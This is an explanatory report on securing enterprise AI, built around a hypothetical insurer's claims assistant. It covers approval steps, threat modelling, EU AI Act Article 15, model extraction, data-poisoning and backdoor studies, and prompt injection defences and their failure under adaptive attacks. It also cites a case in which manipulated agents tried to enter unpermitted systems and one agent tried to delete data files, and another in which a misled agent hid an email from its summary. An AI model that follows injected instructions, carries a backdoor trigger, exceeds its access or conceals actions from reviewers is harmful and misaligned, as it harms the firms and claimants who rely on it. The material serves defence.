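Under one provision, developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems withstand attacks on the AI, unexpected inputs and failures. This is too strong to take literally, because nobody can ensure that a language model will resist every prompt injection. ETSI itself warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) offers a more workable reading. It acknowledges that organisations do not always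 prevent breaches, and advises teams to plan for detecting an attack and recovering from it. A company that copies the provision into its own policy would benefit from including this advice.

### From the register to retirement

The table shows how the insurer could turn the provisions of these documents into a single approval procedure. None of the documents sets out such a procedure or specifies which manager signs at each stage.

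| Step | Who decides | Record left | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the AI register | Head of claims, as owner | Owner, purpose, data, AI provider and provisional risk level | Nobody accepts ownership |
| First risk screening | Owner, with security staff and the data custodian | Business need, main risks and planned protections | A simpler tool would do, or the data are too sensitive for the purpose |
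| Threat modelling | Head of security | Assets, threats, controls and remaining risks | A serious threat has no workable control |
| Security requirements | Head of security and the data custodian | Each requirement, with the test that will check it | The team cannot build or afford an essential control |
| Testing | Testers from outside the project | Tests, results and repairs | An essential control fails |
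| Release approval | Senior manager who answers for the risk | Signed decision, conditions and accepted risks | A missing record, an unrepaired fault or too much remaining risk |
| Monitoring | Owner; the security team can suspend the system | Logs, changes and incidents | A serious breach or an untested change |
| Retirement | Owner and data custodian | Proof of deletion and a closed register entry | A legal duty to keep records delays deletion |

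The standard places the asset inventory in the development phase, but the insurer should open a register entry as soon as someone proposes a project, so that security staff can screen the proposal. Teams will have a practical reason to make an entry if the finance department won't release money without one.

In the screening, the company decides whether it needs an AI system at all. ETSI's guide gives the example of a chatbot for simple summaries, where a smaller, task-specific program may do the job with less complexity and risk than a language model. The insurer might find that ordinary search is enough for looking up policy wordings, but not for questions that draw on several letters and invoices. Under the guide, a project that involves personal data should also have a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks.

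Once the team has modelled the threats, it turns each chosen control into a testable requirement. "The assistant must protect confidential information" is too vague to test, so the team could instead write "A handler who cannot open a claim file receives no text from it." The guide recommends linking every control to specific test cases, which also helps an auditor check later whether the control ever worked.

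The standard requires developers to test a system before releasing it and operators to test it before putting it to use. The insurer is both developer and operator, so one team could do all the testing on its own work. The standard only recommends independent testers, so the insurer's policy would need to make them compulsory for sensitive systems. The insurer must also rerun evaluations on the outside model rather than rely entirely on the provider's published results.

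The standard's largest gap is in release approval. The standard requires a security assessment before release, but it does not specify what result is good enough or who may refuse approval. A project could fail its tests, file the report and go live without clearly breaking the testing provisions. ETSI's guide partly fills the gap by suggesting that companies approve a deployment only when the team has completed a threat model. The insurer still has to write down which failures block release, and it should give the decision to someone other than the project manager, who has a deadline to meet.

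Approval applies to the system as it was on the day of the decision, but the provider may later update its model, or the insurer may connect another folder of documents. The standard requires a team to review the threats again whenever it adds or changes a setting. It recommends, but does not require, full retesting after a major update. When ETSI launched a separate specification for continuous checks in January 2026, it argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026). The insurer's approval should therefore lapse after any major change, including one by the provider.

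When the insurer retires the assistant, it cannot delete the model because the provider holds it. It can delete its own instructions, the searchable copy of the claim files and any logs it no longer has to keep, and it can cancel the assistant's access to other systems. If a forgotten copy of the claim files stays online, an intruder can still steal it after handlers stop using the assistant.

### Threat modelling the claims assistant

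Threat modelling is a structured attempt to work out how someone could attack a system, or how it could fail, while the team can still change the design. ETSI's guide recommends mapping how data moves through the system and recording the likelihood and severity of each threat. The team can then choose controls from public catalogues, such as those of OWASP, a software security non-profit, and MITRE, an American research organisation.

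The insurer's team starts by listing the assets, which include the assistant's standing instructions, the policy wordings, past claim files, incoming letters and invoices, and the searchable index the software builds from them. The team also lists staff accounts, the access key for the provider's service, the logs and the assistant's answers. The model belongs to the provider, but the team records it because the assistant stops working without it.

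One threat is a repair invoice with a hidden instruction to describe the claim as genuine and recommend payment. The guide rates this kind of prompt injection as high risk in a recruitment tool but low in one that summarises internal documents. The claims assistant is closer to the recruitment tool, since outsiders write many of the documents it reads and stand to gain from its answers. The main control is to limit its permissions. The assistant can read documents and draft answers, but it cannot approve a payment, change a claim or send a message, and the handler checks the invoice before paying. A hurried handler may still trust a misleading summary.

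Another threat is an answer that reveals a file the handler has no right to see. The control is the insurer's permission check, which works only if the permissions in the archive are correct. A handler who moved to another department last year may still have access to injury claims because nobody removed it.

The team also considers tampering. An intruder with an administrator's password could alter a stored policy wording so that the assistant wrongly tells handlers that the policy excludes flood damage. The insurer can restrict who edits these files, require a second person to approve each change and keep earlier versions to restore. But the second person might miss a small change, and the insurer might reject valid claims before anyone notices.

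The guide also asks teams to consider functions they don't plan to use. If the outside model accepts images but the assistant needs only text, the insurer should block image input. If it later lets handlers upload photographs of invoices, it must repeat the analysis, since a photograph can also contain hidden instructions.

Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Under the ETSI standard, operators choose controls based on cost and their own tolerance for risk, among other factors. Two insurers could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same assistant and both comply. The standard adds a written analysis that a supervisor or auditor can challenge.

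### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act makes some security duties compulsory, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, companies must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Iberdrola's policy has a very similarly worded clause, probably taken from the Act.

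The article is more specific about attacks than any of the company policies. Where appropriate, it requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, though that arguably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I lists the EU's product safety laws, such as those on lifts. The claims assistant probably falls outside both, because it only helps handlers with existing claims. If the insurer reused it to price life policies,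 Article 15 would apply.

Article 15 does not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. Companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. Six days before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed both. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The legislators said that delays in technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

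The amended law also exempts high-risk systems that a company puts into use before the relevant date, unless the company significantly changes their design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A private company could therefore launch a system in November 2027, leave its design largely alone and never come under Article 15. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to put off redesigns, including some that would improve security.

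When the article applies, companies and regulators will have to decide what "appropriate" means. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between their legal terms and the language of machine-learning research. Technical standards written for the Act could narrow that gap. Until they are ready, a company has to choose its own level of protection and be able to justify it.

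### Paperwork and proportion

A company can complete every step in the table without making its systems safer. A team might copy its last threat model, change the project's name and collect signatures from managers who have not read it. Slow approval can also increase the risk it was supposed to reduce, because some claims handlers waiting for a tool that would save them hours may paste letters into a private chatbot instead.

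NCSC and CISA accept part of this objection in their 2023 guidelines, acknowledging that security by design takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life. They argue that it avoids costly redesigns later, which is plausible, since restricting an assistant's permissions is easier before other software depends on them. But they give no figures for the cost or the saving, so a company cannot tell from the guidelines whether the work would pay for itself on a small project.

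The usual advice is to match security effort to risk. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI with international partners, recommends this for AI in general. Enel already does this with its two-stage screening of AI projects.

The guides show how the process could be lighter. ETSI describes a small organisation that records its risk assessments on a shared web page and bases its threat models on reusable templates, without a formal approval board. For a company that sells access to a large language model, it recommends a review by specialists from several disciplines. Sotiropoulos also interprets "regularly" according to risk, from continuous checks for high-risk systems to yearly checks for low-risk ones. With this approach, the insurer could spend an afternoon approving a tool that rewrites public brochures and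 several weeks on the claims assistant.

This addresses the complaint about delay better than the one about paperwork. Scaling relies on the first screening, and a team in a hurry has an incentive to describe its project as low-risk. A harmless tool can also become sensitive when somebody connects it to customers' letters. The security team should therefore check a sample of the low-risk ratings itself, and the insurer should screen a project again whenever its data or permissions change.

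Companies can also collect some of the evidence without forms. ETSI's guide suggests automatic logs of changes to models, datasets and prompts and, for critical systems, storage that nobody can overwrite. These logs show what the team changed, whereas a signature shows only that somebody approved a description of the changes. An auditor could also ask which projects the company has refused, delayed or redesigned. If a large company has approved hundreds of AI projects without changing any, its approval steps are probably a formality.

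## Protecting models, training data and outputs: the controls and their test results

Once a project team has worked out how someone could attack its system, it has to choose controls and test whether they work. Researchers have repeatedly tested the newer, AI-specific controls since 2025. Controls that depend on a model recognising an attack have mostly failed against persistent attackers.

### Guarding the model files

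A builder should let only a few engineers, and the programs that run the model, read the model's weights. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), from the security training organisation SANS, also recommends encrypting the stored files and using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that other programs on the same machine cannot read. Encryption stops a thief from reading the files on a stolen disk, but it does not stop an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account, because the system decrypts the files for that account.

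A company can detect tampering by comparing a model file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the recorded hash. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash, so publishers add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company's software should check both before it loads a model. A model trained on poisoned data can still pass both checks, because they don't show whether the model was safe when the publisher signed it.

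Separate environments keep experiments away from the live system. If an engineer opens a malicious file in the development environment, the file should not be able to reach the live model or customers' data. Separation does not protect against a bad model that the team approves and releases through the normal process.

Our hypothetical insurer holds no model files, and its nearest equivalent is the access key for the provider's service. It should use one key for testing and another for the live claims assistant, so that it can cancel a leaked test key without interrupting the handlers' work.

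### Copying a model through its answers

None of these measures prevents model extraction, because extraction doesn't require access to the model's files. The usual technique is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers often use distillation legitimately, for instance to make a cheaper version of their own model. It becomes extraction when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

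In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had collected billions of tokens from these models through millions of requests.

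A query limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. It makes copying slower and more expensive, but it applies to each account separately. The agencies describe companies that spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They therefore recommend that AI companies share information about suspicious traffic and watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

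A query limit also has to be low enough to hinder copying, which may be lower than ordinary customers would accept. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested six extraction methods and ten defences on open models. In one comparison, they trained a student model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on answers from a teacher model with 70 billion. With the simplest method, the student averaged 60.7% on six standard tests after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. A cap between 100 and 10,000 queries would therefore have made almost no difference to its score. But the student was already a capable model before this training, so it is unclear how much of its score came from the teacher's answers.

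Providers also look for patterns in the traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in an extraction campaign can look plausible alone, so a detector has to examine many together. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. Two of the detectors recognised an attack that generated its questions from templates, but questions taken from public collections largely passed as normal traffic. The researchers measured false alarms on only four batches of harmless queries, too few to estimate how many honest customers a detector would cut off.

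The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers when a provider suspects copying. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of doing this, including paraphrasing the answers, adding deliberate errors, shortening them and removing the reasoning. Only removing the reasoning seriously harmed the model trained on the answers. That model scored 31.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 67.8% when trained on unaltered answers, but its ability to write code did not suffer. Withholding the reasoning from everyone would also make the service less useful to honest customers. Jiang used small, related models and a copier who made no effort to clean up the answers. A more skilful copier would probably do better, so the finding that the other methods failed is more likely to hold elsewhere than the finding that removing the reasoning worked.

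Some providers may prefer to put a hidden statistical mark in their answers and look for it in suspected copies. In tests by Liu and colleagues, student models trained on marked answers did not consistently carry the mark. *Caliber* (2026), a proposal for making extraction more expensive, points out that attribution comes only after the copy is in circulation. A mark that survives might support a lawsuit, but it would not get the model back. A company that sells access to its own model can therefore promise to limit and monitor queries, but it cannot promise that nobody will copy the model.

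### How much poison a model needs

Training data need different controls because much of the material comes from outside the company. ASD's ACSC and its American, British and New Zealand partners recommended in May 2025 that companies keep a provenance record, which shows where each item came from and every later change to it. The record should be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but not alter old ones. If the company finds a poisoned file, it can trace the source and look for other files from the same place.

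Hash checks help companies detect changes made to a public dataset between the day a curator lists it and the day they download it. The agencies estimate that attackers can exploit that gap to poison a dataset effectively for roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. But neither a hash nor a provenance record exposes a document that was malicious from the start.

Validation means searching for poisoned documents before training, using software that looks for odd text and people who read samples. The chance of finding them depends on how many an attacker needs. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. This made large models look safer, because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

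Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

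Reading samples of the training data is a poor way to find the poisoned documents. A random 1% of the documents would include two or three of the 250 on average, but for the largest model in the experiment, that sample would be about 2.6 billion tokens, far more than people could read.

A company that fine-tunes a model can protect its training data more easily, because the dataset is smaller and mostly its own. It can restrict who may add or change examples and have a second person approve each batch. Write permissions do not stop an authorised contractor from supplying bad examples, and adding more clean data helps little. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

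Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and the experiment did not test whether the effect would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then gave each model clean further training so that it could run commands on a computer. With a trigger of a kind found in everyday work, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 92.7% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 10.5% with a trigger that an attacker would have to plant.

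Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. They also matched clean models on ordinary capability tests, so such tests would not have revealed the problem before release.

The two results together do not show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. The 0.1% in the later experiment amounts to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in the 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues had some success with about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier amount. Both teams put the poison directly into the training data, so neither measured how much an outsider would have to publish for enough of it to get past a developer's filters. The leading commercial models are also far larger than any in these experiments.

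### The documents an assistant reads

The claims assistant reads the claim files but is not trained on them, so the insurer's main concern is who can see the files through the assistant and who can change them. The insurer's permission check addresses who can see them. Abugharbia and colleagues recommend placing such a check in the software that searches the documents, because people can often get round access rules built into the model itself. The check does not stop a handler with access from forwarding the answer to someone without access.

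Write permissions stop most employees from changing a policy wording. They do little to stop prompt injection, because the insurer wants claimants and repairers to send it documents. The insurer can label those documents as untrusted, remove hidden text and scan for suspicious instructions before the assistant reads them. These steps should catch crude attempts but may miss an instruction written in ordinary prose.

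Deleting files reduces what a later intruder or careless query can expose. The insurer has to remove a file from the archive, the searchable index, the backups and the logs. The guidance from ASD's ACSC also includes securely erasing a drive before anyone reuses it. If a company has fine-tuned a model on the file, deleting it does not remove what the model learned. The surest remedy is to retrain an earlier version of the model without that file.

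### Prompt injection defences under attack

Scanning incoming documents is one of several defences against prompt injection. Developers also train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, mark where outside text begins and ends, or use a second model to screen for attacks. Many of these defences had almost perfect results in their designers' tests, often because the tests used a fixed list of known attacks. Real attackers can change an attack after it fails.

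*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way. The designers of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attackers beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The gap was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a 4-billion-parameter model. Averaged across the defences, the success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Before buying a defence, a company should therefore ask whether the vendor's testers could change their attacks in response to it.

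People are effective attackers too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models working as agents. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is a concern when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 320 attempts.

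The success rates of the competition's attacks have fallen below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker from a group of AI agents that shared notes. It could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in only one scenario each. The attacker only had to trigger an unrelated action, often a harmless one, so the test measured whether a model follows an outsider's instructions, not whether it would agree to do damage.

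The results depended heavily on which model led the attack. Gemini 4 Argon held out in every scenario for the first 150 attempts when older Gemini models led the attack, but in only 87% of scenarios when Gemini 4 Argon itself led it. A good test result can therefore go out of date when attackers obtain a better model, even if the defended system hasn't changed.

The team switched off the separate protections that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller trial with those protections on, an attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That trial used an older Gemini model, a weaker attacker and different scenarios, so it cannot be used to measure how much the protections helped. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies need several layers of defence rather than relying on making the model itself more resistant.

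### Filtering and checking outputs

Because some injections will succeed, companies also check the model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secret values, such as a login token, into a model's hidden instructions. An adaptive AI attacker then tried to extract them in more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually failed, as did a two-stage filter on incoming messages. A simple program that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions let none of the secrets through in 15,000 attacks, half of them with other defences also running.

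That perfect score may overstate how well the filter works. The researchers detected leaks by searching for exact text, just as the filter did, so a reworded or encoded secret could have escaped both. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

Exact matching is still useful for access keys and account numbers, because the company knows what must not appear. Medical reports are harder to filter because there are many ways to describe an injury. The filter has to estimate whether a text is sensitive, so it will block some harmless text and let some sensitive text through.

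Suppose a large company's staff send 100,000 prompts a day to an outside AI service, and 1% of them contain sensitive data. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are illustrative. Each day, the filter would stop 950 of the 1,000 sensitive prompts, let the other 50 through, and block 990 of the 99,000 harmless prompts.

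In general, with N prompts, a sensitive share s, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f:

leaks = N × s × (1 − c)

harmless prompts blocked = N × (1 − s) × f

The company can usually make a filter stricter, but it then blocks more harmless work. The lenient and strict settings below are also invented.

| Setting | Sensitive prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Leaks a day | Harmless prompts blocked a day |
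|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 99 |
| Original example | 95% | 1% | 50 | 990 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 10 | 4,950 |

At any of these settings, sensitive prompts would leak every day, so the company could not keep a promise to prevent leakage. To let through fewer than one sensitive prompt a day, the filter would have to catch more than 99.9% of them. A second, equally accurate filter would cut the 50 leaks to two or three, but only if the two filters' errors were independent. Filters built on similar examples are likely to miss the same prompts. The company could honestly promise to run a filter, measure its error rates at set intervals, and keep its most sensitive files off the service.

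Staff will complain about the 990 harmless prompts that the filter stopped, but the 50 leaks are harder to find because they are scattered among the 98,060 prompts that passed. A reviewer who read 200 of those at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no leak. It would be more efficient to test the filter with prompts that contain invented medical reports and count how many it misses. This test would still not cover prompts that staff type into unapproved tools, because those prompts never reach the filter.

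ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend treating an output as just as sensitive as the material behind it, which can reduce a company's reliance on filters. The insurer would then store a summary of a medical report under the same restrictions as the report. This limits who can read the summary later but does not make it accurate.

The insurer should validate an output before another program acts on it. If the assistant fills in a payment form, ordinary software can check that the amount is within the claim's limit and that the payee matches the file. These checks will reject a payment to an unknown account, but they will not detect that the assistant has accepted a false repair bill if the amount and payee pass.

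Logs of prompts, answers and retrieved files let the company reconstruct an incident, but they do not prevent one. Human review can stop an error before it does harm, but only if the error is visible. A reviewer cannot see from a summary that it leaves out an important letter.

### When the output is an action

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending a message, changing a file or making a payment. If the insurer turned its claims assistant into an agent that settles small claims, a hidden instruction in an invoice could cost the company money before anyone read the assistant's answer.

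The insurer should give the agent its own account instead of having it use a handler's. The security team can then tell from the logs which actions were the agent's, and can suspend it without locking out the handler. A separate account does not stop prompt injection, because an agent that follows injected instructions is still using a valid login.

Under the principle of least privilege, the agent receives only the permissions its task requires. Abugharbia and colleagues also advise against giving one agent several tools. The insurer could let one agent read claimants' letters but not make payments, and have separate software check a form before paying from it. The agent could still misuse the permissions it needs. For example, an agent allowed to write to claimants could send one claimant's details to another. Kurakin and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking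 actions into a damaging one, so reviewing permissions one at a time may miss the danger.

The insurer can require a person to approve consequential steps, which might include payments above a certain amount, changes to bank details, deletions and messages to outsiders. The approver needs reliable information, which a misled agent may not provide. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks generally had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary for the user. The insurer's approval screen should therefore take the payee and amount directly from the payment software, not from the agent's description.

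Approval also becomes less useful as requests multiply, because a person who sees hundreds a day will start to approve them without reading them. Abugharbia and colleagues suggest approval for high-stakes decisions and lighter monitoring for moderate risks. They give no test results for approval or least privilege. Even without tests, there is strong reason to expect least privilege to work, because an agent cannot use a payment tool it does not have. Approval is less dependable because it relies on a person paying attention.

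### From the laboratory to a company's own system

The insurer cannot use the competition's 0.5% or 8.5% as the chance of a loss in its risk assessment. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. Their participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A dishonest repairer would know much less about the claims assistant, but could keep sending invoices for months. The competition did not cover attacks that build up over several exchanges.

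A laboratory test also cannot reproduce the insurer's permissions, documents and staff, or confirm that the insurer's controls are running. A model that is safe enough when it only drafts summaries may be dangerous when it can pay claims.

Some testing is moving closer to real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further rounds of the competition, held up to August 2026, and a three-week bug bounty with prizes for successful attacks on the software that runs agents in production. This should reveal faults in the vendors' products, but each customer will still connect its own files and choose its own settings.

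The insurer therefore has to test its own installation. It could put harmless instructions into invented invoices, send them through a copy of the system, and check whether the assistant's draft changes, whether the logs record the attempt and whether a handler notices. The test should run long enough for the attacker to learn. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, one defence had leaked only a fragment of the hidden instructions after 25 rounds but nearly all of them by round 277. If the insurer's testers fail to break the system, that shows only that they could not do it with the time and tools they had. The insurer should retest after major changes and when stronger attacking models become available.

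## Vetting outside AI providers: purchase checks, contracts and supervisors' reviews

The insurer can test its own installation of the claims assistant, but not the computers the provider runs the model on. It cannot see how long the provider keeps handlers' prompts, which of the provider's staff can read them, or when the provider changes the model version. It has to learn these things from the provider, put the important ones into the contract, and find ways to check them afterwards.

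### Finding and sorting the AI in a purchase

A company can vet only the AI it knows it is buying. Suppose the insurer has used the same document-scanning program for years, and the supplier adds automatic summaries in a routine update. Claimants' letters may now go to a model provider the insurer has never assessed, because nobody filed a purchase request that would have triggered a check. The Global Financial Markets Association pointed out to regulators in July 2026 that AI is increasingly common inside services that are not sold as AI (GFMA, 2026).

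The regulators had published a draft guide the month before. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes a case study of how some internationally active banks buy AI. These banks read suppliers' release notes to spot new AI features that nobody has approved. The method takes little effort, but it works only if the supplier mentions the feature.

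An "AI bill of materials", which lists the models, software libraries and data sources behind each AI use, would be more reliable. The Cyber Risk Institute, a financial-industry body, suggested that firms keep one. If attackers compromised a widely used model, the insurer could look up which of its products contained it. But the insurer would have to get the list from its suppliers, who may not know what their own suppliers use.

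Once a company has identified which purchases include AI, it sorts them by the data they will handle and the consequences of a mistake, much as it screens its own AI projects. A tool that summarises injury claims handles medical data, so it should get a full review even if a person makes every decision. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* suggests a short questionnaire for every new system and a deeper investigation of any that show signs of high risk.

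The banks in the FSB's case study also sort purchases by whether the AI is a model they will customise, a finished service or a feature of a wider product. This affects what the buyer can check. The insurer can run hundreds of test questions through a model it is customising, but if it buys a scanning program with a summary button, it may not even be able to find out which model writes the summaries.

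### Evidence before the order

At Enel, staff cannot finalise a purchase request until they have the supplier's technical and contractual documents for the AI functions, someone has verified those documents, and the company has completed whichever second-level risk assessment applies. The timing matters because, before the purchase, the supplier wants the sale and the buyer can still choose another product. Once hundreds of employees rely on the tool, a missing document is unlikely to stop anyone using it.

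Enel's rule is also easy to audit, because an auditor can compare the date of the assessment with the date of the request. But free tools and features added in updates may never generate a purchase request, so the rule could miss them. Verifying a document may also mean only checking that it is complete and current, which doesn't show that the product works as described.

Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, developed its supplier standards while testing the government's AI ethics principles. iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use* describes an early version, under which the company asks suppliers how they built a system, what data they trained or retrained it on, and whether they regularly assess it for bias. Telstra also names one person who is ultimately accountable for each decision to buy, deploy or resell an outside AI system. A group from several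 departments must approve any system that informs decisions that significantly affect people.

These questions are mainly about fairness. A supplier could answer all of them well and still keep customers' prompts for years or leave them open to intruders. Having the accountable person is more useful for security, because otherwise the department that wants the tool, the procurement office and the security team tend not to take responsibility for the purchase. Telstra accepts that it remains responsible for how purchased AI performs, and admits that sharing accountability with suppliers "is not a simple exercise".

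Providers can offer several kinds of evidence. A model card describes a model's data, intended uses, limitations and known errors, but the provider writes it. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an outside audit. That audit covers how the provider governs its AI, so a certified provider can still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in an invoice. The FSB says these forms of evidence are generally not specific to finance and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a firm's own systems.

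The buyer's own tests are better evidence on that point. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that one large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. A supplier questionnaire would probably not have revealed this, because the behaviour depended on what the agents could access inside the insurer.

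When a provider will not or cannot supply enough information, the FSB recommends compensating controls, which are steps the buyer takes to reduce the risk. It describes a large insurance company that wanted a language model for its claims department, although the vendor admitted that it did not fully understand how the model produced its answers. The company gave the system to only some of its claims staff, had qualified people check the output before use, and sent none of it directly to customers. It planned to expand access only after more testing. The FSB calls such controls "sub-optimal", and if they cannot reduce the risk enough, the firm may have to do without the product.

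Our insurer could adopt the same restrictions. They would limit the damage from wrong answers but would not protect the claim files, because each prompt from the pilot group would still go to the provider, whether or not a person checks the reply. To keep the files confidential, the insurer needs to send less data or obtain enforceable terms.

### What each contract term prevents

The FSB recommends contract terms on monitoring, audit, access to information, data security, continuity and termination. The banks it studied have also added terms on data retention and notice of changes. The table applies the main terms to the claims assistant.

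| Term | Failure it addresses | How the insurer could check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | Claimants' letters shape a model that other companies use | Account settings; an audit of the provider's data handling | The insurer cannot inspect the training itself |
| Retention limits | An intruder at the provider steals prompts from years ago | Deletion records; an audit of storage and backups | A court may order the provider to keep data |
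| Incident notice | The insurer hears of a leak too late to warn claimants | Compare the date of each notice with the date of the incident | The provider must first notice the breach |
| Audit rights | The provider's controls exist only on paper | An audit of its own, or one shared with other customers | An audit covers a sample at one time |
| Subcontractor terms | A company the insurer has never assessed receives claim files | A current list with locations and tasks | The insurer may have no contract with the subcontractor |
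| Notice of model changes | An update makes the assistant easier to mislead | Rerun the same tests at regular intervals | The notice may be too short for retesting |
| Exit terms | The provider withdraws the service and the insurer cannot recover its data | Export the data and rehearse a move | A replacement may behave differently |

How well a ban on training with "customer data" protects the insurer depends heavily on how the contract defines that term. The definition may cover the letters that handlers upload but omit the assistant's answers, handlers' ratings of those answers, or records of how handlers use the service. The insurer should list each of these in the contract. It should also ask what else the provider may do with the data, because a provider that never trains on a prompt may still store it and let its staff read it.

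If the provider deletes prompts after a few days, an intruder finds less to steal, but investigators may have nothing to examine when someone discovers a problem months later. The insurer can keep its own logs under its own access rules, but it then bears the risk of storing them and should limit retention as strictly as it requires the provider to.

Incident clauses may also miss attacks that are specific to AI, because many companies wrote them to cover stolen or lost data. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant recommend paying a false claim, no data has left the company, and the provider could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. GFMA has called for clearer categories of AI incident, including data poisoning and prompt injection, and for an explanation of how they fit existing reporting duties. Until regulators agree on categories, the insurer has to define them in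 its own contract.

A clause on model changes matters because a provider can replace the model behind a service without altering anything the customer sees. The FSB warns that buyers may be unaware of such changes. The insurer could ask for the right to stay on a tested version for a fixed period. That would give it time to test the new version but delay any security improvements.

Buyers can also ask for warranties and indemnities, so that the provider pays if it breaks a promise. The money may cover the cost of notifying claimants, but it cannot make a leaked medical report private again.

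### Dividing the duties

Contract terms need to match what each party can control. Companies can start with the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the platform provider (which connects models to other services), the application provider and the AI customer. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) lists the customer's tasks alongside the providers' tasks for each control.

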